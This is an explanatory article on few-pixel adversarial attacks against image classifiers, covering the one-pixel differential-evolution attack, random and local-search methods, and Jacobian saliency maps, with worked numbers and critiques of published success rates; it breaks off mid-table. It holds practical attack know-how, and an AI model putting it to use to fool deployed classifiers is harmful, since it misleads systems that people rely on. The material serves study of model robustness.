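# Gradient-free adversarial attacks on image classifiers: single-pixel, local-search and Jacobian saliency map methods

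## Classifiers, adversarial images and what an attacker can see

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "ship". An adversarial attack alters a picture so that the classifier gets it wrong while a person would still see the same thing. Most attacks change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Few-pixel attacks instead change only a handful of pixels, sometimes just one, to whatever colours cause the error. Many of them need no knowledge of how the classifier works inside, because the attacker can submit images, look at the classifier's outputs and adjust the pixels in response.

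NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies all of these as evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model but doesn't interfere with its training. Researchers have known for more than a decade that neural networks are vulnerable to such attacks, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) still describes most state-of-the-art classifiers as susceptible.

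### From pixel values to a label

A grey pixel is one number. A colour pixel is three, one each for its red, green and blue channels. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most papers rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The classifier, nowadays usually a neural network, passes the whole list of numbers through a chain of layers and ends with one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write $Z(x)$ for the logits of an image $x$ and $F(x)$ for the probabilities that a last step, the softmax function, makes out of them:

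$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability. For example, if a network with the classes cat, dog and ship gives an image logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the label is "cat".

Softmax preserves the order of the classes but compresses differences between logits when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Raising the cat logit from 10 to 12, for example, would raise the probability of "cat" only from 0.9998 to 0.99998. An attacker who reads probabilities from a very confident classifier may therefore see almost no change even when the logits change substantially.

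Three collections of images supply nearly all the experiments in this field:

| Dataset | Content | Pixels per image | Values per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | grey images of handwritten digits, ten classes | 784 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 small colour images, ten classes | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs, 1,000 classes in the usual version | 50,176 at 224×224 | 150,528 |

The size of ImageNet images varies between papers because researchers resize the photographs to suit the network under attack. In *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of attacks and defences, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) consider MNIST and CIFAR-10 too small and simple to be a hard test and prefer ImageNet. The difference in size matters a great deal for few-pixel attacks, because one pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 image and about a fifty-thousandth of an ImageNet one.

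### What counts as success

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, define an adversarial image as one that the network labelled correctly before the change and labels wrongly after it. An attack's success rate is therefore measured only on images that the network originally labelled correctly. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right and an attack breaks 45 of those, the attack's success rate is 50%. The classifier's robust accuracy, the share of all test images that it labels correctly and the attack fails to break, is 45%.

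An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one wrong class that the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the chosen class. Getting a cat classified as a dog may take a much smaller change to the image than getting it classified as a ship. Carlini and Wagner therefore report targeted results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest one and a random one. They also point out that an attacker can turn a targeted attack into an untargeted one by running it against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image, though this takes many more runs.

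Between "still a cat" and "now a dog" the attacker needs some measure of progress, and for untargeted attacks the usual one is the margin. With $f$ for the class scores and $y$ for the true class,

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

In the example, the margin is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 on the logits, or 0.42 on the probabilities. The label is wrong once the margin drops below zero. A pixel change that lowers the logit margin from 1.0 to 0.7 is worth keeping even though the label stays "cat", but an attacker who sees only labels could not tell it from a useless change. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) minimises the margin in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks it minimises the cross-entropy of the target class, which is minus the logarithm of that class's probability. For "dog" in the example, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.24, or about 1.4, and it falls towards zero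 as the probability of "dog" rises towards 1.

### How large a change is

Attackers limit the size of the change they make, and researchers measure that size in three main ways. For example, if an attacker turns a four-pixel grey image with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) into (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4), the change is (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0).

- Its L0 size is the number of entries that differ, here 2.
- Its L2 size is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$.
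- Its L-infinity size is the largest single difference, 0.4.

Adding 0.1 to all four pixels instead would give an L0 size of 4, an L2 size of 0.2 and an L-infinity size of 0.1. This second change is much smaller than the first by L2 and L-infinity, but its L0 size is the largest possible. Few-pixel attacks allow large L2 and L-infinity sizes, and often visible specks, to keep the L0 size small.

With colour images L0 becomes ambiguous. A 32×32 colour image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 values, and papers differ on which of the two they count. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its channels changes, and say that they do not find the alternative meaningful. The Jacobian saliency map attack, one of the earliest few-pixel methods, counts each channel separately, so that recolouring one pixel can cost 3. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan keep two words for the two things, a "coordinate"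 being one channel at one location and a "pixel" all the channels there. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, write their limit for a list in which each entry is one pixel, but their attack sets red, green and blue together, so theirs is a count of pixels. (As printed, their formula asks for fewer than $d$ changed entries with $d = 1$, which would allow no change at all; they must mean at most $d$.)

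Whether a limit counts pixels or channel values shifts results by several percentage points. Croce and colleagues ran their attack on two ImageNet networks with each kind of limit. The networks misclassified 98.2% and 95.8% of the images when the attack could change 50 pixels, and 92.8% and 88.8% when it could change 50 channel values. This gap is expected, since changing 50 pixels can mean changing 150 values, and they warn that the two settings are not directly comparable.

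A pixel budget of $k$ allows an attack to change at most $k$ pixels, each to any valid colour. Many attacks try only corner values, where every channel is at its minimum or maximum. An RGB pixel has eight corner values, including black, white and pure red.

### What the attacker can see

A query is one image submitted to the attacked classifier, together with the output the classifier returns. Which attacks are possible depends on how much information that output contains and whether the attacker has access to anything else.

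With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its derivatives without the training data. With score-based access, the attacker sees only the probabilities or scores that the classifier returns, which are enough to compute a margin. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the top label. In the literature, "black-box" can mean score-based or label-only access, and sometimes an even weaker position in which the attacker cannot query the model before the final attempt.

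Real services do not always fit these categories. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), the Google Cloud Vision service returned scores for a varying number of top classes, and those scores did not add up to one. An attacker could lose access to the true class's score as soon as that class dropped off the list. In *SoK* (2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues treated such partial scores as a separate level of access and found little work on it. They adapted existing methods and set a new best result for partial scores, but it still fell short of the best label-only attacks, which use less information. More information should not make an attacker weaker, so this gap probably reflects where researchers have focused their effort.

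In a label-only attack, the attacker has no scores to show whether a small change to the original image brings it closer to being misclassified. The attacker therefore usually starts from an image that already has the wrong label and works back towards the original. In *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted attack that reads only the top label, the attacker needs at least one image that the classifier already assigns to the target class.

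An attacker without white-box access can also train or download a surrogate model, attack it with full knowledge of its weights, and hope the resulting image fools the real classifier too. Carlini and Wagner cite this route as a reason for assuming white-box access when they test a defence.

### Gradients, the Jacobian and two attacks that use them

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on labelled examples. The usual loss is the cross-entropy of the true class. White-box attackers instead hold the weights $\theta$ fixed and compute the gradient $\nabla_x L$ of the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ with respect to the image $x$. The gradient has one derivative per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. A positive entry means that raising that value slightly would raise the loss.

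The Jacobian holds more. It is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value,

$$J_{ji} = \frac{\partial f_j(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

with a row for each class: 30,720 entries for CIFAR-10 and about 150 million for ImageNet. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, set out how the two are related. By the chain rule the gradient of the loss is the derivative of the loss with respect to the class scores, multiplied by the Jacobian. For cross-entropy on the logits this works out as a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, in which each class has its probability as its weight and the true class has its probability minus one. In the cat example,

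$$\nabla_x L = -0.34\,J_{\text{cat}} + 0.24\,J_{\text{dog}} + 0.10\,J_{\text{ship}}.$$

An attacker who has only the sum cannot recover the rows. To push the classifier towards "ship", the attacker wants to know which pixels raise the ship score and lower the other two, and the full Jacobian contains this information. Computing it takes more computation, in proportion to the number of input values times the number of classes.

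Most white-box attacks make do with the gradient. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Every value moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its derivative, so the L-infinity size of the change is $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a convolutional network misclassified 87% of CIFAR-10 test images after this single step.

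Goodfellow and colleagues explain its strength with a linear model, where a score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, the step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With $n = 3{,}072$, $m = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the shift is 4.6. Changing one colour pixel of average weight across its full range shifts the score by at most 0.15. If networks were linear, a few-pixel attack could not rely on adding up many tiny effects and would have to find pixels with unusually large weights.

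Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves the result to the nearest allowed image. For an L-infinity limit, the projection clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the valid range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only first derivatives would do much better.

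That conjecture came from experiments with L-infinity limits. It may not carry over to small pixel budgets, because a derivative describes small steps and a few-pixel attack may change a pixel from black to white in one step. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the error in the margin change that the gradient predicts. For a pixel with $C$ channels, the error is at most $\lambda C/2$, where $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient changes over that pixel's range of colours. Gradients can also be misleading because of gradient masking, which makes them uninformative without making the model robust.

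### Which methods are gradient-free

The one-pixel attack and the greedy local-search attack are gradient-free and use only the model's outputs. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack searches with an evolutionary algorithm and uses the class probabilities. For the local-search attack, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan need the probability of the true class and the list of top labels. They also tried a cruder version that alters randomly chosen pixels and needs only the label.

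The Jacobian saliency map attack is not gradient-free. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture and weights, and they compute its Jacobian, which they call the "forward derivative". Researchers group the method with single-pixel and local-search attacks because it also changes a few pixels greedily. Unlike FGSM and PGD, it differentiates the class scores rather than a training loss. It appeared first, in November 2015, followed by local search in December 2016 and the one-pixel attack in October 2017.

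An attacker without the weights can still estimate derivatives by making small changes to an image and querying the classifier after each one. Suya and colleagues classify such methods as gradient estimation, separate from gradient-free attacks. A saliency map attack that uses estimated derivatives therefore does not need white-box access, but it is still a derivative-based method.

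## Finding one pixel with differential evolution

An attacker who may change only one pixel has to choose both the pixel and its new colour. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take any of 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible changes. Su and colleagues search among them with differential evolution, an optimisation method that keeps a population of trial solutions and makes new ones by combining the old ones. For a targeted attack they state the problem as

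$$\max_{e(x)} \; f_{adv}(x + e(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e(x)\|_0 \le d,$$

where $x$ is the image, $e(x)$ the change, $f_{adv}$ the probability of the target class and $d$ the number of pixels the attacker may change.

### The search, step by step

Storn and Price (1997) designed differential evolution for functions without usable derivatives, including quantities that can only be measured by experiment. They compared it with two methods based on simulated annealing, and only differential evolution found the lowest point of every test function. Su and colleagues chose it because they expected it to get stuck in local optima less often than gradient descent or greedy search.

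A candidate is a list of five numbers for each pixel it changes: the x and y coordinates and the new red, green and blue values. A three-pixel candidate therefore has fifteen numbers. Su and colleagues start with 400 candidates, drawing positions uniformly and each colour value from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. Nearly a third of the colour values drawn this way fall below 0 or above 255. Su and colleagues don't say what happens to those values, but if the code clips them to the valid range, the search starts with many colour values of exactly 0 or 255.

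In every generation, each candidate gets one child. In the standard method the child of candidate $i$ comes from three other candidates, picked at random:

$$v_i = x_{r1} + F\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3})$$

Su and colleagues set the scale factor $F$ to 0.5. The difference in the brackets adjusts the step size without further tuning. While the candidates are scattered over the image, the differences are large and children land far away. Once the candidates gather around a promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search refines the position and colour there.

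Storn and Price follow this with crossover, which mixes some of the parent's numbers into the child. Su and colleagues leave crossover out, so a child's only connection to its parent is that the two compete. The attacker applies the child's pixel to the original image and queries the classifier with the result to get the child's fitness. If the child does better than its parent, it replaces the parent. Because each child competes with only one parent, a single strong candidate can't quickly displace the rest, and several quite different pixels can remain in the population.

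The fitness is the probability of the target class in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, which the search maximizes, and the probability of the true class on ImageNet, which it minimizes. The search runs for at most 100 generations, or 40,000 queries. It stops earlier if the target class's probability exceeds 50% in a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, or if the true class's probability falls below 5% on ImageNet.

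A target class with a probability above 50% must be the top label, but a true class below 5% can also be the top label, because with 1,000 classes all the others could be lower. Su and colleagues therefore decide whether the attack succeeded by comparing the true class with the highest-scoring other class at the end of the run. The 5% rule can also waste queries, since the label may change long before the true class falls that low.

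### A sign error and a worked generation

Su and colleagues' paper gives the child formula as $x_{r1} + F(x_{r2} + x_{r3})$, where the plus sign inside the brackets is almost certainly a misprint for a minus sign. With $F = 0.5$, the children's average coordinates and colours would be twice the population's. On a 32×32 image with an average position of 16.5, the average child would be at position 33, just off the edge. A population that had settled on one good pixel would produce children at double that pixel's coordinates, so the search could never converge.

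Storn and Price describe the step as adding a weighted difference. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018) prints the plus sign again but explains the formula in words as a difference between two candidates. The Python adversarial attack library torchattacks calls a general differential evolution routine instead of writing out the formula, so its code doesn't support the plus sign either.

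The following invented numbers show how one child comes about. The image shows a cat and the target class is "dog".

| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| $x_{r1}$ | 10 | 18 | 240 | 30 | 60 |
| $x_{r2}$ | 22 | 9 | 180 | 120 | 200 |
| $x_{r3}$ | 16 | 13 | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Half of $x_{r2} - x_{r3}$ | 3 | −2 | 40 | −20 | 80 |
| Child | 13 | 16 | 280, clipped to 255 | 10 | 140 |

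Suppose the parent's pixel gives "dog" a probability of 0.08 and the child's gives it 0.19, so the child replaces the parent. Another parent scores 0.21 and its child 0.15, so that parent stays. After 400 such comparisons, the best candidate might score 0.27, which is below 0.5, so the next generation begins. With the plus sign, the child in the table would have been at (29, 29) with a red value of 380.

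Su and colleagues plotted the true class's probability over the generations for successfully attacked images. The probability sometimes fell smoothly and sometimes dropped abruptly between generations. The search seems to work partly by gradual improvement and partly by finding a much better pixel by chance.

### Two very different success rates on CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), Network in Network and VGG16. All three are convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. They used one set of test images from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, and another from the original CIFAR-10 test set.

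| One-pixel attack | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle images, untargeted | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle images, targeted | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Original test set, untargeted | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original test set, targeted | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |

The Kaggle experiment used 500 images per network and ran nine targeted searches on each image, one for every other class. An untargeted attack counted as successful if at least one of the nine searches worked. The experiments on the original test set ran a direct untargeted search on 500 images and, separately, nine targeted searches on each of 300 images.

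The Kaggle test set is an unusual sample of CIFAR-10. Su and colleagues found that some of its 300,000 images were duplicated, rotated, clipped or blurred, and that some had a few random bad pixels. According to *CIFAR 10*, a dataset card for a copy of the competition files, Kaggle scores only 10,000 images and added the other 290,000 as junk to discourage cheating. A random draw of 500 would contain about 17 scored images.

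Su and colleagues also kept images that the networks had misclassified, and treated each network's own prediction as the true label. If a network classified a cat as a dog, they counted a pixel change that switched its prediction to "cat" as a successful attack. On the original test set they attacked only correctly classified images, as is usual. They attributed the lower success rates on that set to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on its cleaner images. A pixel that lowers the leading class's confidence by 0.2 may change the label if that confidence started at 0.5, but not if it started at 0.95.

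Su and colleagues never varied these differences one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. They report that the networks misclassified 12% to 15% of unaltered test images. If the error rate on the Kaggle images was similar, counting misclassified images can explain at most 15 percentage points of a gap of 32 to 46. The altered images and the lower confidence that comes with them probably explain most of the rest. Su and colleagues also made small changes to two of the networks between the experiments, and they cut the budget for the targeted searches on the original set to 300 candidates and 50 generations.

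The best-known success rate for the attack is 68.36%, which Su and colleagues give in their abstract. It is the average over three networks on the Kaggle images. The same average on the original test set is 29.7%. The Kaggle result means that some one-pixel change changed the network's answer for about two thirds of the images, most of which were already altered. The 30% figure is a better estimate of the share of a network's correct answers that one pixel can turn into errors, and it applies to three convolutional networks with accuracies of 85% to 88% on unaltered images.

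This was easy to miss because the paper changed between versions. In the abstract of the first version (October 2017), Su and colleagues reported success on 73.8% of test images, with an average confidence of 98.7%. In the February 2018 version, they reported the 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53% as results on the CIFAR-10 test set, without mentioning Kaggle. They attributed the same three numbers to the Kaggle images only in a later version, when they also added the experiment on the original set. In one caption of that version, they still conclude that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images", next to rates of 35.20% and 31.40%.

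### More pixels and larger images

Changing three pixels instead of one on the Kaggle images raised the untargeted success rate on AllConv from 68.71% to 86.53%, and the targeted rate from 19.82% to 40.57%. With five pixels, the rates were 86.34% and 44.00%, but it isn't clear for which network, because Su and colleagues name AllConv in the description of the experiment and Network in Network in the caption of the results. If the caption is right, the corresponding one-pixel rates are 72.85% and 23.15%. Either way, the extra pixels roughly doubled the targeted success rate, a larger relative gain than for untargeted attacks.

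On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with a single pixel and a direct untargeted search. The attack succeeded on 16.04% of 150 images, with an average confidence of 22.91%. The small sample gives the success rate a margin of error of about six percentage points. The February 2018 version of the paper had reported 41.22% success on 600 images, but the winning wrong class had an average probability of only 5.5%, so no class clearly stood out among AlexNet's 1,000. For the later experiment, Su and colleagues drew new images, converted them from JPEG to a lossless format and resized them in a specified way. They warn that such preprocessing can affect the success rate.

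*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop from 68% on CIFAR-10 to 16% on ImageNet to the larger input and richer features. That may be part of the reason, but the ImageNet search also had the same 40,000 queries for a space about 50 times as large, and it used a different network, a different fitness function and one run per image instead of nine.

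### Which classes turn into which

The attack succeeded much more often for some pairs of classes than for others. Changing one pixel often made the network classify a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as an automobile. The pattern was roughly symmetric, in that if many images of class A could be misclassified as class B, many images of B could usually be misclassified as A. On average, each Kaggle image could be misclassified as about two other classes. AllConv could be made to classify one picture of a dog as any of the nine other classes, depending on which pixel was changed and to what colour, with almost 100% confidence each time.

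The symmetry had exceptions. Network in Network often mislabelled altered ships, but the attack could seldom make it label other images as ships. On the original test set, altered ships were often classified as airplanes, but the reverse was rare. Su and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry depends on the shape of a class's region in image space and how close natural images are to its edge. In a long, thin region, most images are near a boundary and easy to push out, but the region is a small target for images from other classes. They didn't measure the regions, and the exceptions on the Kaggle images differed between networks, so an attacker couldn't count on the same class being weak in every network.

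In the 2018 follow-up, Su and colleagues propose using the pattern to plan targeted attacks. If attacks often turn airplanes into ships but rarely into trucks, an attacker could first get an airplane classified as a ship, then alter it further to get it classified as a truck. They infer this from counts of successful attacks on natural images and do not report testing it. An airplane with a few altered pixels may not respond to the second step as a real ship would, and that step would also use more of the pixel budget.

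### Cost, and the comparison with random guessing

Finding an adversarial image took an average of 12,400 queries on Network in Network, 16,000 on AllConv, 20,000 on VGG16 and 25,600 on AlexNet. At 400 queries per generation, that is 31 to 64 generations. These averages seem to cover only successful searches. A search that never reaches its target uses all 40,000 queries, and about four in five targeted searches on the Kaggle images failed. Nine failed searches on one image would have used 360,000 queries. By comparison, trying all eight corner values at every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries.

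Running nine targeted searches also gained little over a direct untargeted search. On the original test set, Su and colleagues report untargeted success rates of 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33% when they combine the nine searches, and 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% for the direct search. Even with their reduced budget, the nine searches could use up to 135,000 queries per image. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong label results should therefore use the direct search.

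Whether evolution is needed at all depends on how well random guessing does. Su and colleagues tried random pixels with random colours on the Kaggle images and compared the results with differential evolution:

| | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Random pixels and colours | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |

The paper gives contradictory budgets for the random search. It reports 100 attempts per image, but a few lines later it reports that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. That number matches neither the 100 attempts nor the 40,000-query limit of a single evolutionary search.

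The two readings lead to different conclusions. If random search made 80,000 attempts, it tried about 78 colours per pixel, yet on VGG16 it broke only about a quarter as many images as differential evolution. Working combinations of pixel and colour would then have to be extraordinarily rare, and differential evolution very good at finding them. If random search made only 100 attempts, working combinations must be common in many images, since so few guesses broke half of them on AllConv. The second reading looks more plausible. It would make the experiment good evidence that many of the Kaggle images are fragile, but poor evidence that differential evolution beats random search with the same number of queries, because differential evolution had hundreds of times as many. Su and colleagues report no random baseline for the original test set, where it would be more informative.

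The pixel changes are large. Successful attacks on the Kaggle images changed each colour channel by 123 to 145 levels on average, about half its range, and those on AlexNet changed it by 158. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial images as the result of tiny changes to many inputs adding up. Su and colleagues suggest that this explanation may not be necessary, since changing one pixel can be enough. But because that one change is large, one-pixel attacks show a second way to cross a decision boundary, which is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation.

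### Later evolutionary variants

The 2018 follow-up is mainly an attempt to make the changed pixels less visible. Su and colleagues allowed five pixels and added the size of the colour change to the fitness, which the search now minimised:

$$\text{fitness} = 0.25\,P_t + 0.75\,C$$

$P_t$ is the probability of the true class, and $C$ is the average colour change, scaled by 256. The experiments also tested different values of $F$ and several kinds of crossover, using 500 CIFAR-10 images per network.

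Lowering $F$ from 0.9 to 0.1 reduced the average colour change on AllConv from 25.7 to 20.3 levels per channel. The success rate fell from 72.00% to 70.63%, a difference too small to mean much with 500 images. Crossover made no clear difference to the success rate either, which stayed between 70.86% and 72.29% across the nine settings tested with $F = 0.5$. The paper's explanation is that a pixel's position and colour only work together, so a child that takes its position from one candidate and its colour from another usually loses what made either of them good.

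With the best settings, the attack succeeded on 72.29% of images on AllConv, 78.24% on Network in Network and 61.28% on VGG16. These rates again include images that the networks may have misclassified before the attack. They are close to the one-pixel rates on the Kaggle images, but the colour changes were about 19 to 25 levels instead of more than 120. The searches didn't need fewer queries, and every variant used its full 40,000 on average.

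Su and colleagues suggested replacing differential evolution with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and, after each generation, shifts and stretches that distribution towards the better ones. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of one-pixel attacks and report that CMA-ES converges faster on small datasets but produces less diverse solutions, with success rates of 26% to 50% on traffic signs and handwritten digits. They also describe a particle swarm attack on facial-expression classifiers, in which candidates move through the search space and are drawn towards the best positions found so far. This attack halved the computing time by searching only groups of similar neighbouring pixels.

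The reported gains from these variants are mostly in speed or visibility. The studies don't establish that any variant has a higher success rate than differential evolution, because they used different images, networks and budgets. Morshed and colleagues therefore warn against ranking the algorithms by their published rates. They also found almost no tests on vision transformers, a newer family of image classifiers, so it is unclear how well any of the rates carry over to them.

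By default, the torchattacks library runs its one-pixel attack with 10 candidates for 10 steps. This takes little more than 100 queries per image, compared with up to 40,000 for each search in the original attack. The library's version also stops as soon as the label changes instead of waiting for a probability threshold. With about 100 queries, the search can't try more than a tenth of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, let alone refine a colour. A low success rate with these defaults may only mean that the search was too short. A researcher who wants to compare a network's results with those of Su and colleagues has to raise both the number of candidates and the number of steps.

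## Which pixels decide, and cheaper ways to find them

The number of queries a one-pixel attack needs depends mostly on how many pixels in the image would work and where they are. An attacker can guess if one pixel in twenty works, but if only one in a thousand does, the attacker needs either many queries or a way to identify promising pixels.

### Guessing pixels at random

Before the one-pixel attack appeared, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan defined a pixel as critical if changing it alone makes the network misclassify the image. Their label-only algorithm, RandAdv, picks a pixel at random, changes its colour, submits the image and checks whether the returned label is wrong. It runs one trial for every two pixels in the image, or 512 trials for a CIFAR-10 image. The share of trials that produce an error is an unbiased estimate of the share of critical pixels, and the attack succeeds if at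 least one trial produces an error.

The new colour depends on a strength $p$. RandAdv works on normalised images, in which dark values are negative and bright ones positive, and it sets channel $b$ of the pixel at $(x, y)$ to

$$p \times \mathrm{sign}(I(b, x, y)).$$

With $p = 1$, a pixel with the values (0.4, −1.1, 0.2) becomes (1, −1, 1). Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried $p$ = 1, 5, 10 and 100 on 1,000 test images from each of four datasets, leaving out images the network already misclassified. The share of critical pixels grew with $p$. On CIFAR-10 with $p = 100$, almost 80% of the pixels were critical.

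A strength of 100 is far outside the valid colour range, though. If the normalisation subtracts 0.5 from each value and divides by 0.25, valid values run from −2 to 2, so a value of 5 is more than twice the limit and a value of 100 is fifty times the limit. No ordinary image file can store such a pixel. The first layer of a convolutional network multiplies pixel values by filter weights, so a pixel at fifty times the limit has fifty times the influence of one at the limit and outweighs its neighbours. The 80% is therefore not an estimate of how many pixels an attacker could use in practice. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledge the problem and designed their local-search attack partly to avoid it.

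Within the valid range, RandAdv probably misses some critical pixels. It tries only one colour per pixel, and a pixel that fails with that colour may be critical with another. It also keeps the sign of each channel, so a bright pixel can become brighter but never black. Even so, at $p = 1$ RandAdv found pixels that changed the predicted class, including one that changed it from automobile to truck and another from cat to dog.

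RandAdv found fewer critical pixels in MNIST and in STL-10, a dataset of 96×96 colour photographs. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest this is because most MNIST pixels are background and a single pixel matters less in a larger image. For ImageNet they changed random sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of a 224×224 image, with larger perturbation strengths and up to 5,000 trials per image. Stronger changes again made more sets critical. The ImageNet networks came with their own normalisation, so the strengths aren't comparable with those for CIFAR-10. It is also unclear which of the 50 pixels in a successful set mattered.

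The number of critical pixels can differ enormously between images. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) looked for them in MNIST digits with symbolic execution, a program-analysis technique that treats an input as an unknown and solves for values that change the output. An image of a 2 had one attackable pixel out of 784, while an image of a 7 had 47. If $w$ of $N$ candidates work and an attacker tries them in random order without repeats, the expected number of tries before the first success is

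$$\frac{N + 1}{w + 1}.$$

That is about 393 tries for the 2 and 16 for the 7, assuming the attacker picks the right colour each time. The same analysis covered pairs of pixels. Many of the working pairs included a pixel that worked alone, but several did not, so an attacker who combined only pixels that work individually would miss them.

### How one pixel's effect spreads

A network's answer depends on the whole image, so it is odd that one pixel can overturn it. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced what happens inside the network. Each convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called feature maps, one for each filter. Vargas and Su ran a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, on a CIFAR-10 image before and after the attack, then subtracted one set of feature maps from the other. For layer $i$ and filters $k$, their propagation map is

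$$PM_i = \max_k \left(FM_{i,k} - FM^{adv}_{i,k}\right),$$

which gives the largest difference at each location. A second version averages over the filters instead. As printed, neither formula takes absolute values, so the first would ignore a filter whose response only rises, and in the second rises and falls would cancel. Since Vargas and Su write of absolute differences in their abstract, their code may well take them.

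In one successful attack, which made the network classify the image as an automobile, the difference began as a small spot and spread, growing and fading from layer to layer, until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map in the last layer. Some of this spread follows from the architecture. With 3×3 filters, a pixel affects a 3×3 area in the first layer, a 5×5 area in the second and a 33×33 area in the sixteenth, enough to cover a CIFAR-10 image. Layers that shrink the feature maps let the effect cover the map in fewer layers. Every pixel can therefore affect a large part of the last layer, and it remains an open question whether successful pixels have a stronger effect than failed ones.

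A changed pixel's effect can stay strong through to the network's last layer even when the attack fails. Vargas and Su moved the changed pixel to places where the attack failed. In an image of a cat, the effect almost vanished by the last layer. In an image of a horse, it was at least as strong as in the successful attack and lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%. In an image of an airplane, it was similarly strong, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Across 1,000 attacks, 318 of which succeeded, the average differences didn't separate successes from failures either. The only visible distinction was that successful pixels tended to be closer to the centre of the image.

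The label must therefore depend not only on the size of the disturbance but also on which features change and how the final layers weigh them. In *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) looked at the features that a CIFAR-10 network passes to its final layers under Pixle, an attack that rearranges a small number of pixels. Most features changed only slightly, but a small subset changed a lot. This fits with Vargas and Su's averaged maps, where the difference was concentrated in a few feature maps. A map of the largest difference at each location can look bright all over even if most filters' outputs hardly change.

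Vargas and Su also propose that an adversarial pixel works by distraction, drawing the network's attention away from the parts of the image that normally determine its class. They didn't test this, and the airplane example shows that a strong disturbance can leave the network's answer, and possibly its attention, unchanged.

### Whether neighbouring pixels work too

The part of Vargas and Su's study that is more useful to an attacker tests how precisely a pixel has to be placed. They ran the one-pixel attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and counted only attacks on correctly classified images as successes. For each success, they tried the same colour once on a random one of the eight adjacent pixels and once on a random pixel anywhere in the image.

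| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original one-pixel attack | 59% | 33% |
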